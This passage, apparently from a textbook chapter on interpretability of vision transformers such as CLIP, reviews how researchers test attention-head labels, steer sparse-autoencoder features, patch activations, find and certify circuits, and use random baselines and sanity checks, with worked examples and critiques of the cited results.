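The test of whether CLIP uses the labelled heads is run on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. CLIP often misclassifies a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. Worst-group accuracy is its lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background.

Gandelsman and colleagues read the TextSpan sentences, picked the heads that seemed to be about location, and replaced those heads' direct contributions with averages. For comparison, they did the same with ten random heads and reported the best of five attempts.

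| Worst-group accuracy | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Location heads averaged | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |
| Ten random heads averaged, best attempt | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |

The rise from 48% to 73% in ViT-L is good evidence for the use claim that the direct contributions of these heads, as a set, help cause CLIP's mistakes on unexpected backgrounds, which an attention map could not have shown. The best of five attempts with ten random heads gave a gain of 10 points, so some of the improvement may not depend on the labels, although taking the best of five makes the baseline demanding.

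The experiment removed the heads together, so it does not show that each one matters. "Location" may not be the best name for what they share, because heads that respond to the colour or texture of water could produce the same result. Other heads may pass on information about the background indirectly, which Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge they did not study. People chose the heads by reading sentences, and other people might have chosen differently.

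### Later tests of head labels

Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, repeated the experiment, making their own choice of heads based on the TextSpan sentences. Worst-group accuracy in ViT-L rose from 44.5% to 61.8%, a gain of 17 points, compared with the 25 points Gandelsman and colleagues found. The gains for the other two models were close to the original gains. Yeo and colleagues warn that annotators may disagree about what a set of sentences means. This could explain the smaller gain in ViT-L, although the starting accuracy also differed.

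Yeo and colleagues' own method chooses heads automatically. It uses images whose background doesn't match the bird to find the heads with the largest direct contribution to the choice between the two classes. Heads that stand out mainly when CLIP is wrong become candidates for encoding the misleading background, and those that stand out mainly when CLIP is right become candidates for encoding the bird. The method averages the background heads. In the bird heads, it amplifies directions that separate the classes according to descriptions from GPT-4o. Yeo and colleagues chose the heads on validation images and measured accuracy on separate test images.

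| Worst-group accuracy | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 49.7% | 44.5% | 50.3% |
| Background heads averaged | 62.5% | 51.8% | 60.5% |
| Bird heads amplified | 67.3% | 72.9% | 69.7% |
| Both | 73.3% | 74.6% | 71.3% |
| Both, on random heads | 36.9% | 15.2% | 43.1% |

Most of the improvement in ViT-L came from amplification. Averaging alone gained 7 points, but it involved only one head. The control with random heads combines averaging and amplification, so it doesn't test averaging separately. Amplifying class directions in the wrong heads could do enough harm to hide any effect of the averaging. Testing the claim about the background heads therefore requires a control that only averages random heads.

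The background heads from Waterbirds were also tested on CounterAnimal, which contains photographs of animals in unusual surroundings. CLIP classifies these photographs among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. With the Waterbirds heads, the full method raised accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.1 points. Removing the heads chosen from TextSpan sentences lowered it by 1.3 to 3.6 points. The large gains on Waterbirds are therefore weak evidence that a "location" label predicts a head's effect on other data.

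A list of sentences about lakes and forests could describe a head that represents the background or one that connects the background with a type of bird. Yeo and colleagues also used a second task to separate these roles. They had CLIP name the background instead of the bird, and searched for the heads behind its answers. Removing these heads made CLIP much worse at naming the background. Removing the heads they had blamed for the mistakes about birds did much less damage, and CLIP could still largely name bird and background together. They conclude that the blamed heads connect the background with a type of bird, while other heads represent the background itself.

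#### Do consistent labels identify important heads?

In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) asked whether heads with clear labels matter more than others. For their Concept Consistency Score, ChatGPT proposes one label for a head's top five TextSpan sentences, and three language models judge whether each sentence fits the label. The score is the number of sentences, from 0 to 5, that all three models judge to fit. On 100 sentences from each of three CLIP models, these judgments largely matched one author's (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was at least 0.81).

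Madasu and colleagues then measured total effects by setting the attention weights of the chosen heads to zero while CLIP was running. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The numbers of heads follow from the score distributions in the paper.

| Model and training data | Intact | Heads scoring 5 removed | Heads scoring 0 or 1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
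| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 68.22% | 51.70% (10 heads) | 65.38% (4 heads) |
| ViT-B/16, LAION | 76.92% | 65.55% (13 heads) | 72.51% (6 heads) |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 78.28% | 75.66% (16 heads) | 77.55% (11 heads) |
| ViT-L/14, LAION | 83.37% | 80.07% (21 heads) | 83.25% (3 heads) |

Removing the high-scoring heads always caused a larger loss here, but there were more of them. For the ViT-B/16 trained on LAION, the loss per head was 0.9 points in the high-scoring group and 0.7 in the low-scoring one. On CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, removing that model's 6 low-scoring heads caused a larger loss than removing its 13 high-scoring ones.

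The researchers also compared the high-scoring heads with the same number of random heads from the rest of the model, averaging the results over five draws. The random heads mattered less in all the models, though the gap was smaller in the larger ones. This comparison matches the number of heads but not their position. In the OpenAI ViT-B/16, six of the ten high-scoring heads are in the last layer, where direct effects are large. Ten heads drawn at random from the remaining heads in the last four layers would include fewer than two from the last layer on average. Drawing as many random heads from each layer as there are high-scoring heads in it would show how much of the gap is due to position.

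Removing heads gives better evidence for their labels when the task matches those labels. In ViT-B/16, removing the heads labelled as location heads cut accuracy from 22.8% to 14.1% on naming the country where a photograph was taken, while removing heads for unrelated concepts had little effect. The pattern was weaker for objects. In ViT-B/32, removing object heads lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 1.6 points, compared with 0.6 for location heads and 0.4 for colour heads. An earlier paper, *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (Madasu, Lal and colleagues, 2024), had found more consistent labels in larger CLIP models. Consistency alone is evidence about what a head responds to, and these removals add some evidence about how the model uses it.

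### Steering SAE features

Ablation asks what the model loses without a component. Steering tests a different prediction: if an SAE feature means "dragon", strengthening it should push CLIP towards the answer "dragon". To set a feature with direction n to strength s, one changes the activation x to

x′ = x + (s − f(x)) n

where f(x) is the feature's normal strength. This form leaves the part of x that the SAE cannot reconstruct untouched. If a researcher instead replaces x with the SAE's edited reconstruction, the reconstruction itself changes the model. In their work on the *Prisma* toolkit, Joseph and colleagues found that inserting unedited reconstructions sometimes even lowered CLIP's loss. An improvement after steering then has to beat the score with the plain reconstruction. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), which steers CLIP's class token to raise its accuracy without naming any features,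 includes a reconstruction-only variant.

#### How many features can be steered

In their study of steering, Joseph and colleagues trained SAEs with 49,152 features on the residual stream of CLIP ViT-B/32. They set one feature at a time to a fixed strength at every token, and compared CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words before and after. If p and p′ are a word's probabilities before and after steering, the feature's steerability is

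S = the average over images of Σ (p′ − p)²

with the sum running over all the words. If steering moves nearly all the probability from a thin spread over the vocabulary to n words in equal shares, S is about 1/n. It is 1 for a single word and 0.1 for ten.

Joseph and colleagues counted a feature as steerable if S exceeded 0.1. In the last layer, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled features (11%) were steerable at a strength of 150, and about 100 moved almost all the probability to one word. The steerable share was typically 10% to 15% in the deeper layers. As the strength increased, the "dragon" feature came to favour the word "dragon", while a feature labelled "apache" spread its effect over "aircraft", "aviation", "rescue" and other helicopter-related words.

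A similar share of the residual stream's coordinates, which the paper calls neurons, was steerable. The features reached more of the vocabulary in total, but each neuron reached more words on average than each feature did. A quarter of the features (12,000 directions) gave access to about 550 words, and a quarter of the neurons (192 directions) gave access to about 50.

Steerability measures how concentrated an effect is, regardless of what the words mean. A feature that pushed CLIP equally towards "carrot" and "organization" would score 0.5, as Joseph and colleagues acknowledge. A high score in the last layer is also less surprising than it sounds, because little more than a normalisation and the projection follows that layer. A very strong feature therefore outweighs the image, and the output depends only on which text vectors lie closest to the feature's direction. This would explain why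 strengths above 150 changed nothing further. Random directions of the same length would also favour some words at that strength, and scoring them would show how many steerable features to expect by chance.

#### Suppressing features, and the side effects

Steering can also weaken features, and Joseph and colleagues used stronger controls when they tested this. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, they tried to stop blond hair from influencing CLIP's classification of gender. They selected the features that were more active on average for blond people, chose the threshold on validation images, and set the features to zero on test images. At the best layers, worst-group accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. Zeroing random features never raised it in this setting, and removing neurons selected in the same way raised it to at most 78.9%. With random features zeroed, accuracy was almost exactly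 the same as in the unmodified model, so inserting the SAE cannot explain the gain.

The gain is small, though. Accuracy in this group moves in steps of 0.56 points, which suggests that the group has about 180 images and that six more of them were classified correctly. With a looser threshold, under which the other groups could lose up to 4% of their accuracy, the best result was 86.7%, compared with 78.9% for random features. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 22.4% to only 24.6% with the stricter threshold and to 36.6% with the looser one.

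The clearest measurement of a side effect comes from an experiment on 495 features that were more active when researchers added a misleading word to a photograph. Setting these features to zero improved accuracy by 4 to 25 points on three separate collections of photographs with misleading words, and reduced it by 0.7 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs. That loss is small, but it is an average over 1,000 classes, and it could be larger for classes where writing is useful evidence, such as packaging or street signs.

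### Controls for removal and steering

A convincing result needs a comparison with randomly chosen components. These should match the tested components in number and layer, and preferably in the size of their contribution, because removing a long vector disturbs the model more than removing a short one, regardless of what the vectors represent. For steering, the equivalent comparison is with a random vector of the same length, applied at the same strength.

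Testing unrelated tasks shows whether the effect of removing a component is specific. If removing "location" heads hurts the naming of countries, the researcher should check that it hurts the naming of animals less, and that removing "animal" heads hurts the naming of animals more than the naming of countries. Without the second check, the result could arise because the location heads matter more for everything, or because naming countries is easier to disrupt.

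Changing a component by several different amounts helps to separate a real effect from damage. One can scale a head's deviation from its average by 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and check whether the behaviour changes steadily. Ma and colleagues did a test of this kind when they capped attention to the class token. For SAE features, the strengths tested should include ones that occur on real images. If an effect appears only at much higher strengths, the direction can produce that effect in CLIP, but this isn't evidence that CLIP normally uses it that way.

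Finally, researchers should not measure the result on the same images they used to choose components, thresholds and strengths. With 144 heads or 49,152 features to choose from, some will improve almost any score by luck. A separate test set from the same source guards against this. Testing whether a head's label predicts its effect on other kinds of photographs requires a different dataset, as CounterAnimal showed.

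## Patching activations and finding circuits

A circuit claim is about how components pass information to one another. Ablation and steering don't show where a component got its information or which later components use it. Researchers can test these connections with activation patching, which copies an activation from the model's run on one image into its run on another. They can patch a component's whole output, or only what it passes to one other component.

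### Clean and corrupted images

Activation patching needs two images that differ only in the property under study. For the mug that CLIP classifies as a piano, the clean image might show the mug with the word on its label, and the corrupted image the same mug with a blank label. The researcher runs CLIP on both images and saves the activations. In a third run, on the corrupted image, they replace one head's output with its output from the clean run and let the later layers recompute.

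Let the margin again be the score for "piano" minus the score for "mug". If it is 4 for the clean image, −6 for the corrupted image and −1 after the patch, the head has restored

(−1 − (−6)) / (4 − (−6)) = 0.5

or half of the difference that the word makes. Copying in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, tests whether the head is necessary. The two directions can disagree if the model is redundant. When either of two heads is enough for "piano", restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting one changes nothing.

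Whatever a head adds to every image is the same in both runs, so it does not affect the patching result, whereas it would affect the result of zero ablation. The drawback is that patching detects only what differs between the two images, so the choice of corrupted image determines what the experiment measures.

Suitable pairs are easier to make with text than with images. A researcher can swap one name in a sentence for another and leave every other word unchanged. A zebra in a photograph may cover dozens of patches, some of which also contain grass, and it has no standard substitute. Covering it in grey would have effects of its own, as in deletion tests, and using a different photograph would also change the background and lighting.

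### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test a circuit, researchers keep its parts intact, replace everything else with activations from corrupted images or with typical values, and measure how much of the behaviour survives. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* defines the faithfulness of a circuit C as

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m(C) is the class score with only the circuit intact, m(G) is the score of the full model and m(∅) is the score with nothing intact. For completeness, one removes the circuit from the full model and computes the same fraction for what remains. The circuit is complete if this fraction is close to zero. A circuit is minimal if removing any part of it would lower its faithfulness. Checking every smaller subset is rarely feasible, so papers usually report the circuit's size instead.

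Suppose a model has three components. Components a and b carry the same signal, which adds 3 points whether one or both supply it. Component c adds 1 point.

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Fraction left when the circuit is removed | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and c | 4/4 = 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 | Yes |
| b and c | 4/4 = 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 | Yes |
| a, b and c | 4/4 = 1 | 0 | No, because a or b can go |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful. The two smaller ones are also minimal, but they share only c, so a researcher who finds one of them has found a sufficient set of components, not the only one. The completeness test would show that each is missing components, but the only complete circuit in this model isn't minimal.

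### Vi-CD: pruning connections in a ViT

Researchers had mostly looked for circuits of connections in language models, while in vision models they had usually looked for sets of important neurons or channels. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) introduced Vi-CD (Visual Circuit Discovery), which finds the connections that a ViT needs to recognise one class.

For the corrupted images, they used a dataset in which a segmentation model had found the object in each ImageNet photograph and an inpainting model had filled the gap with plausible background. The method then has four steps:

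1. Take 128 photographs of the class that the model classifies correctly, together with their inpainted copies.
2. Represent the model as a graph. The nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLP blocks and the final class scores. An edge runs from each node to every later node that takes its output from the residual stream.
3. Go through the edges one at a time. Replace what travels along the edge with the activation from the inpainted copy, and measure the change in the target class's score. If the change is below a threshold, leave the edge patched for good. Otherwise, restore it.
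4. Run the model with only the surviving edges carrying clean activations, and count how often it still predicts the target class.

The input to node v during these runs is

input(v) = Σᵤ [ k r(u) + (1 − k) r̃(u) ]

where r(u) is the contribution of an earlier node u on the original photograph, r̃(u) is its contribution on the inpainted copy, and k is 1 if the edge from u to v is in the circuit and 0 if it isn't. Patching one edge leaves the sender's output to all other nodes unchanged, so an edge can stay in the circuit even if most of the sender's other connections go.

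Żukowska and colleagues gave all the heads in a layer one shared input node to keep the search manageable. A ViT-B with 12 layers of 12 heads then has 2,041 edges, compared with about 11,600 if every head had its own input node. As a result, Vi-CD can't show which head in a layer uses the information that arrives there.

On a ViT-B trained on ImageNet, Vi-CD found circuits with near-perfect accuracy on the target class using fewer than 10% of the edges (about 200). These circuits were about ten times sparser than equally accurate ones from the best baseline, EAP-IG, which estimates the effect of each edge from gradients averaged over several steps. A simpler gradient method, EAP, did little better than removing edges at random. Vi-CD also had a large advantage on an OpenCLIP model.

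Some of Vi-CD's advantage may come from noisy gradients in ViTs. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* also uses gradients to find circuits, and correcting the gradients raised average faithfulness on a ViT from 74% to 94%. Żukowska and colleagues don't describe such a correction for their baselines. Vi-CD avoids the problem by measuring each edge directly, but it has to patch every edge at least once.

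### Why repeated searches find different circuits

Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search 20 times per class, each time with a different sample of 128 photographs. The intersection over union of two circuits' edges was typically between 0.6 and 0.8. Two circuits of 200 edges with that overlap would share about 150 to 178 edges, whereas two random sets of that size would share about 20. The searches therefore found mostly the same edges, though the circuits were not identical. Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable.

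Żukowska and colleagues interpret the differences as redundancy in the model, meaning that several overlapping sets of connections can do the same job, like components a and b in the example. They suggest treating the result as a distribution over plausible circuits.

The differences could also come from the search, because the data and the criterion may not identify a single circuit. An edge whose effect is close to the threshold will pass with one sample of photographs and fail with another. Each decision also changes the model in which the search tests the next edge, so small differences can accumulate. Overlap rose steadily as the number of photographs grew from 8 to 128, as one would expect if sampling noise caused much of the disagreement. But redundancy could produce the same trend if more data made the search choose more consistently between equivalent routes.

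Another experiment could help distinguish the two readings. In the full model, researchers could patch the edges unique to the first circuit, then those unique to the second, then both groups together. If the groups are substitutes for each other, patching both should do far more damage than the two separate effects would suggest. If they are mostly edges near the threshold, patching both should do little damage.

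#### Certified circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, treat the instability as a fault and try to remove it. Their procedure runs any circuit-finding method 1,000 times on random subsets of the class's images, deleting each image with probability p. A component is in the certified circuit if the method includes it with a probability above a threshold τ. If neither inclusion nor exclusion reaches the threshold, the component is undecided, and the final circuit leaves it out.

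They prove, with 99.9% confidence, that the decisions about all other components stay the same under any r changes to the set of images, where a change adds, removes or replaces one image and

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With their usual settings for images, τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, this gives log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, so r = 1. The guarantee therefore covers a change to one of the 50 images per class. Deleting more images in each run would extend the guarantee to more changes, but the underlying method would have fewer images to learn from.

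This guarantee covers stability but not correctness, so a method that always chose the same wrong components would pass. In the three-component example, a search that always tested a before b would drop a every time, leaving b and c as the certified circuit. Certification addresses the sampling problem, but it can't show whether the model has an equivalent route.

### What accuracy on one class can hide

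Vi-CD measures accuracy only on images of the target class. If that class is zebra, a circuit that made the model answer "zebra" for every photograph would score 100%. A search that preserves this score may discard the connections the model uses to recognise horses, because losing them would have little effect on it.

Anani and colleagues also score each circuit on its own class, and some of their results suggest this problem is real. They tested circuits of channels in a ResNet-101, setting all other channels to zero. The table shows each method's best accuracy over all circuit sizes.

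| Images | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because they fool classifiers) | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| ImageNet-O (objects from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes) | 81% | 93% | 98% |

Anani and colleagues conclude that certification removes misleading cues and keeps what generalises. For example, the channels left out of the "digital watch" circuit mostly responded to hands, wrists and other things that accompany watches. But a subnetwork that is right on 94% of images when the full network is right on 7% may also have lost its ability to give other answers. The 98% score on ImageNet-O also looks more like a bias towards the target class than recognition, because no ImageNet class is correct for those objects.

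The obvious control is to run the zebra circuit on photographs of horses and other animals and count how often it outputs "zebra". Żukowska and colleagues ran a similar test, in which they joined the circuits of two classes. The combined circuit could distinguish the classes without further training, which a circuit that always gave the same output could not do. The ten classes they used, which include a fish, a church and a chain saw, are easy to distinguish, so the test provides little evidence about similar classes such as two breeds of corgi.

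The inpainted images also limit what accuracy can show. Suppose the model recognises ships partly by the water. The inpainted copy still shows water, so connections that carry evidence of water barely change between the two runs, and Vi-CD will prune them. But a pruned connection transmits the activation from the inpainted copy, so it still carries that evidence, and the circuit's accuracy depends partly on information from outside the circuit. Żukowska and colleagues consider it an advantage to leave the background out of the circuit, and it is if the claim is about how the model recognises the object. A claim about how it recognises the class would need corrupted images that remove the background cues too.

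They also tested whether class circuits affect another behaviour. OpenCLIP had to match images with captions, some of which had the names of weapons inserted, and the manipulated captions had a retrieval score of 11.7% (lower is better). Weakening weapon-related directions along the edges of three weapon circuits cut this to between 4.9% and 5.7%, compared with about 9% for equal numbers of random edges. The circuits clearly matter more than random edges, but about 40% of the improvement didn't depend on which edges were chosen.

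### Circuits made of features

The nodes in Vi-CD are heads and MLP blocks, which often have no clear meaning. A circuit whose nodes are learned features can also describe what information the model uses at each stage. The residual replacement model builds such circuits from SAE features in every layer of the residual stream. It averages each feature's activation over all the patches and connects features in neighbouring layers. The search starts with the k features in the last layer that matter most for the class, selects the k features in the previous layer that affect them most, and continues back to the first layer.

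In the circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the early layers contain features for green. Features for round shapes appear in layer 6, features for round fruit in layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9. A circuit of features is easier to understand than a list of heads, but the averaging removes all information about where in the photograph each feature was active. The circuit also doesn't show which attention or MLP blocks turned one feature into the next.

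The researchers validated the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet photographs and averaged each score over a range of circuit sizes. They added a third measure, causality, by ablating the circuit's features in one layer and measuring the relative drop in its features in later layers. The table gives the circuit's score first and a random feature circuit's score second. For the middle measure, 100% means that removing the circuit reduces the class score to zero.

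| Model | Faithfulness | Score lost when the circuit is removed | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 94% / 30% | 99.6% / 78% | 55% / 36% |
| DINOv2 | 85% / 28% | 99.8% / 90% | 55% / 34% |
| CLIP | 82% / 27% | 99.7% / 84% | 54% / 31% |

Removing random features also destroys most of the score, so the middle column looks like the best evidence only if the random circuits are ignored. Faithfulness separates real circuits from random ones much better. The causality scores are useful because they test the claimed connections, which a measure of the final output can't do, but random features account for well over half of the effect here too.

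The researchers also tested individual claims. In the circuit for "freight car", one feature responded to graffiti, which often appears on freight cars in ImageNet. They ablated one such misleading feature for each of seven classes and measured how well the model separated images of the class from images with only the misleading cue. Ablation raised this score from 0.854 to 0.904 (1 is perfect) and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.1 points. They had found each feature in the circuit for a single photograph, so its effect on other images is good evidence that it wasn't specific to that photograph.

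#### Necessary but not sufficient

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, built feature circuits to find out how CLIP recognises abstract concepts in icons. They hypothesise that it does so by recognising concrete things that stand for the concept, as fire stands for anger. They replaced each MLP block with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to predict the block's output from its input using a few active features. With all 12 blocks replaced, CLIP's accuracy on the icons fell only from 74.3% to 72.9%.

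The weight of the edge from feature s to feature t is

aₛ · ∂aₜ/∂aₛ

the activation of s times the rate at which t changes with it. Ding and colleagues traced the positive edges back from the concept's score and obtained circuits of 162 features on average, out of 589,824.

Adding strong random noise to the outputs of the most important features in these circuits reduced the probability of the right concept by a factor of about 4 to 30, depending on how much of the circuit was disturbed. The same noise on equal numbers of random features outside the circuit had almost no effect. But about 95% of the features are inactive on any given icon, so most of the random ones were probably doing nothing. Random features with similar activations would make a fairer comparison.

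In the opposite test, Ding and colleagues kept only the circuit and disturbed everything else. The concept's score was then about as low as with a random set of features. They next restored the outside features, starting with the most active. With 3% restored, the score returned to 50% of its original value, and with 4% to 98%. If these are shares of all the features outside the circuit, 4% is more than 23,000 features, or about four fifths of those active on a typical icon. So the circuit is important to the prediction but can't produce it without a much larger part of the network.

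The names are also partly circular. A feature could receive the label "fire" only for icons in which a language model had reported fire, so every label fits the icon whatever the feature responds to. Three annotators judged that 75% of the links between a concrete label and its abstract concept were specific to that concept, compared with 23% for mismatched pairs. That makes the chains more plausible, but the noise experiment didn't test whether a feature labelled "fire" responds to fire.

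### Testing a claimed algorithm

A circuit shows which parts matter, but researchers can also make claims about what those parts compute. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) tested such a claim on ViTs that decide whether two objects are the same. Each object had one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colours, and two objects counted as the same only if both matched. The proposed algorithm first extracts the shape and colour of each object separately, then compares the shapes and the colours, and answers "same" if both match.

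Lepori and colleagues drew each object to fit exactly within one patch or a block of four, so they knew which tokens to patch. They fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/16 on the task, and it reached 99.3% accuracy. Its attention followed the order that the algorithm suggests. In the first layers, an object's patches attended mostly to one another, and attention to the other object peaked around layer 6.

Many algorithms could produce this kind of attention, so the researchers tested a more specific prediction. If an object's tokens store colour separately from shape, it should be possible to change the colour without affecting the shape. For example, the model calls a red square and a blue square in the same image "different". Copying the colour information from a red object in another image into the blue square's tokens should make the model answer "same". Such swaps worked for both colour and shape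 in the early layers. From layer 5 onwards they did no better than chance, presumably because the comparison had already taken place.

To test how general the model's comparison is, they also inserted colours and shapes that no object had. The model could often compare vectors made by adding two known colours, and sometimes blends of two colours, but not random vectors. Its comparison therefore doesn't depend on memorised objects, but it isn't fully abstract.

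In a harder task, the model has to classify whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or both are mismatched. It has to judge each pair before it can compare the judgements. A linear probe could read the judgement about a pair with near-perfect accuracy from layer 5 onwards. Adding the probe's direction for "different" to a matching pair at layer 5 reliably changed the final answer, but the effect disappeared quickly in deeper layers, even though the probe could still read the judgement there. As a control, the researchers added the "same" direction to pairs that already matched, and this had little effect. A random vector of the same length would be a useful further control.

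The attention patterns alone would have been misleading. On realistic pictures of objects on a table, the fine-tuned CLIP model was 93.9% accurate. A DINOv2 model similarly attended first within objects and then between them, but it was 48% accurate, no better than guessing.

### When a patch opens an unused route

The swaps of colour and shape replaced only part of each token. Lepori and colleagues found that part with distributed alignment search, a method that trains a rotation of the activation space and a selection of directions until the swaps change the model's answer as predicted. Because the search is trained to make the swaps succeed, it might find directions that work for the wrong reason. Lepori and colleagues cite Makelov and colleagues (2023), who warn of this problem and call it an interpretability illusion. Other researchers have disputed Makelov and colleagues' argument.

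Suppose, for example, that an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for a red object and −1 for a blue one, but it has no effect on later layers. The second is 0 for every real image, but setting it to 1 would make later layers output "red". The model normally recognises colour by another route.

Now patch the direction halfway between the two coordinates, copying its value from a red object, with activation (1, 0), into the run on a blue one, with activation (−1, 0). The difference between the two activations along that direction is (1, 1), so the patched activation is

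(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1, and the model answers "red". The patch has activated a route that real images don't use, by combining a coordinate that tracks colour but has no effect on the answer with one that affects the answer but never tracks colour. This makes the direction look, wrongly, as if it stores the colour the model uses.

One check is to patch the two coordinates separately. Copying only the first gives (1, 0), but later layers ignore the first coordinate, and copying only the second leaves it at 0, so neither patch changes the answer. In a real network, one would split the direction into a part that later layers can't read and a part that they can, and test whether patching only the second part still changes the answer. Another check is whether the patched activation resembles any that the model produces on real images. In the example, the patched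 activation is (0, 1), which the model never produces on its own.

Lepori and colleagues applied the search to the residual stream as a precaution. Their swaps failed from layer 5 onwards, which is also reassuring, because a search that could produce the predicted answer from any activations should have succeeded in the later layers too.

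## Random baselines and statistical tests

A null model is a randomised version of the model, data or method in which there is nothing to find, so its score shows what the procedure yields by itself. The random heatmaps in the earlier tests served this purpose. An insertion area of 0.96 means little when a random map gets 0.95.

A single random model may score unusually high or low by luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends analysing B random models in the same way as the real one and computing

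p = (1 + number of random models that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

Suppose a probe for writing is 78% accurate on a trained ViT, and 3 of 99 ViTs with random weights reach 78% or more. Then p = (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04, so the result would be unusual if the trained ViT were another random one. With 20 random models, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just low enough to be significant at the 5% level.

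The comparisons with random heads and with the chance overlap of two circuits were also null models, but they randomised only the choice of components. Randomising the network itself tests whether a result depends on what the network learned.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used random baselines to test heatmaps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the top layer and working down until every layer was random. After each step, they made a new heatmap and measured how similar it was to the original. If a heatmap hardly changes, it can't explain what the model learned. They also trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

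The largest network tested was Inception v3, a convolutional classifier. When its weights were randomized, the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially. The maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, barely changed even when all the weights were random. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no model, so they can look convincing just because objects have edges.

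The result for Integrated Gradients and the product of input and gradient depended on the measure of similarity. Suppose four pixels have values of 0, 0, 1 and 4. If the trained model's gradients are 2, −1, 3 and −1, the products are 0, 0, 3 and −4. If random weights give gradients of −1, 2, −2 and 2, the products are 0, 0, −2 and 8. The rank correlation between the two maps is 1 if the signs are ignored and −1 if they are kept. In the experiments, the signed correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of a bird stayed visible for many more steps because the photograph is itself a factor in the product.

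#### Criticism of the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that heatmaps should depend on the weights but object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. A common measure of similarity, SSIM, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of independent noise have no covariance, so the factor is close to zero and the method that produced them gets an almost perfect result. Noisy gradients benefit from this. When Binder and colleagues blurred the highlighted regions of photographs instead, guided backpropagation clearly outperformed plain gradients, which is the opposite of the ranking under randomisation.

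They also show that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar when upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no upper layers can respond to it, whether trained or random, so the lake should be dark in both maps. Residual connections also preserve similarity, because they carry the signal around a randomised layer. In a ResNet-34, this left the class scores before and after randomising one layer clearly correlated. Every attention and MLP block in a ViT has such a connection, so a ViT with one random block may still compute much of what it did before.

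Other details of the test can also affect its result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that guided backpropagation passes on images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) notes that results can depend on how one draws the random weights. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes averaging each heatmap over noisy copies of the image, or comparing the maps' complexity before and after full randomisation instead of measuring their similarity. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still uses the original test but leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' findings.

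#### Results on ViTs

Two papers apply the test to their own maps for ViTs. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomises the attention layers of a DeiT-S from the top down and shows examples in which the map degrades. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) finds that maps from HiT, a ViT redesigned for patch-level interpretability, have low correlations with the original maps after randomisation. The paper concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the test can't support that conclusion, because noise would also have low correlations.

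An ordinary attention map would almost certainly pass a randomisation check too, because the randomised weights include those that produce the map. But the map would still leave out the transformed values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) accordingly describes passing such checks as necessary but not sufficient. Binder and colleagues' results suggest that passing may not always be necessary, because a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights.

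### Freezing parts of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can also score well without having found the model's features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues first tested this on artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs with the correct number of features and sparsity, and searched each SAE's dictionary for the true directions.

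When some directions were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. At the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of directions account for about 59% of all activity, so an SAE can reconstruct a lot without finding the rest. Rarity doesn't fully explain the failures, though, because the other three designs found almost none of the directions even when all were equally common, while still explaining about 67% of the variance. TopK found 99.9% of the directions in that case.

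In a real network nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that had been prevented from learning part of their solution:

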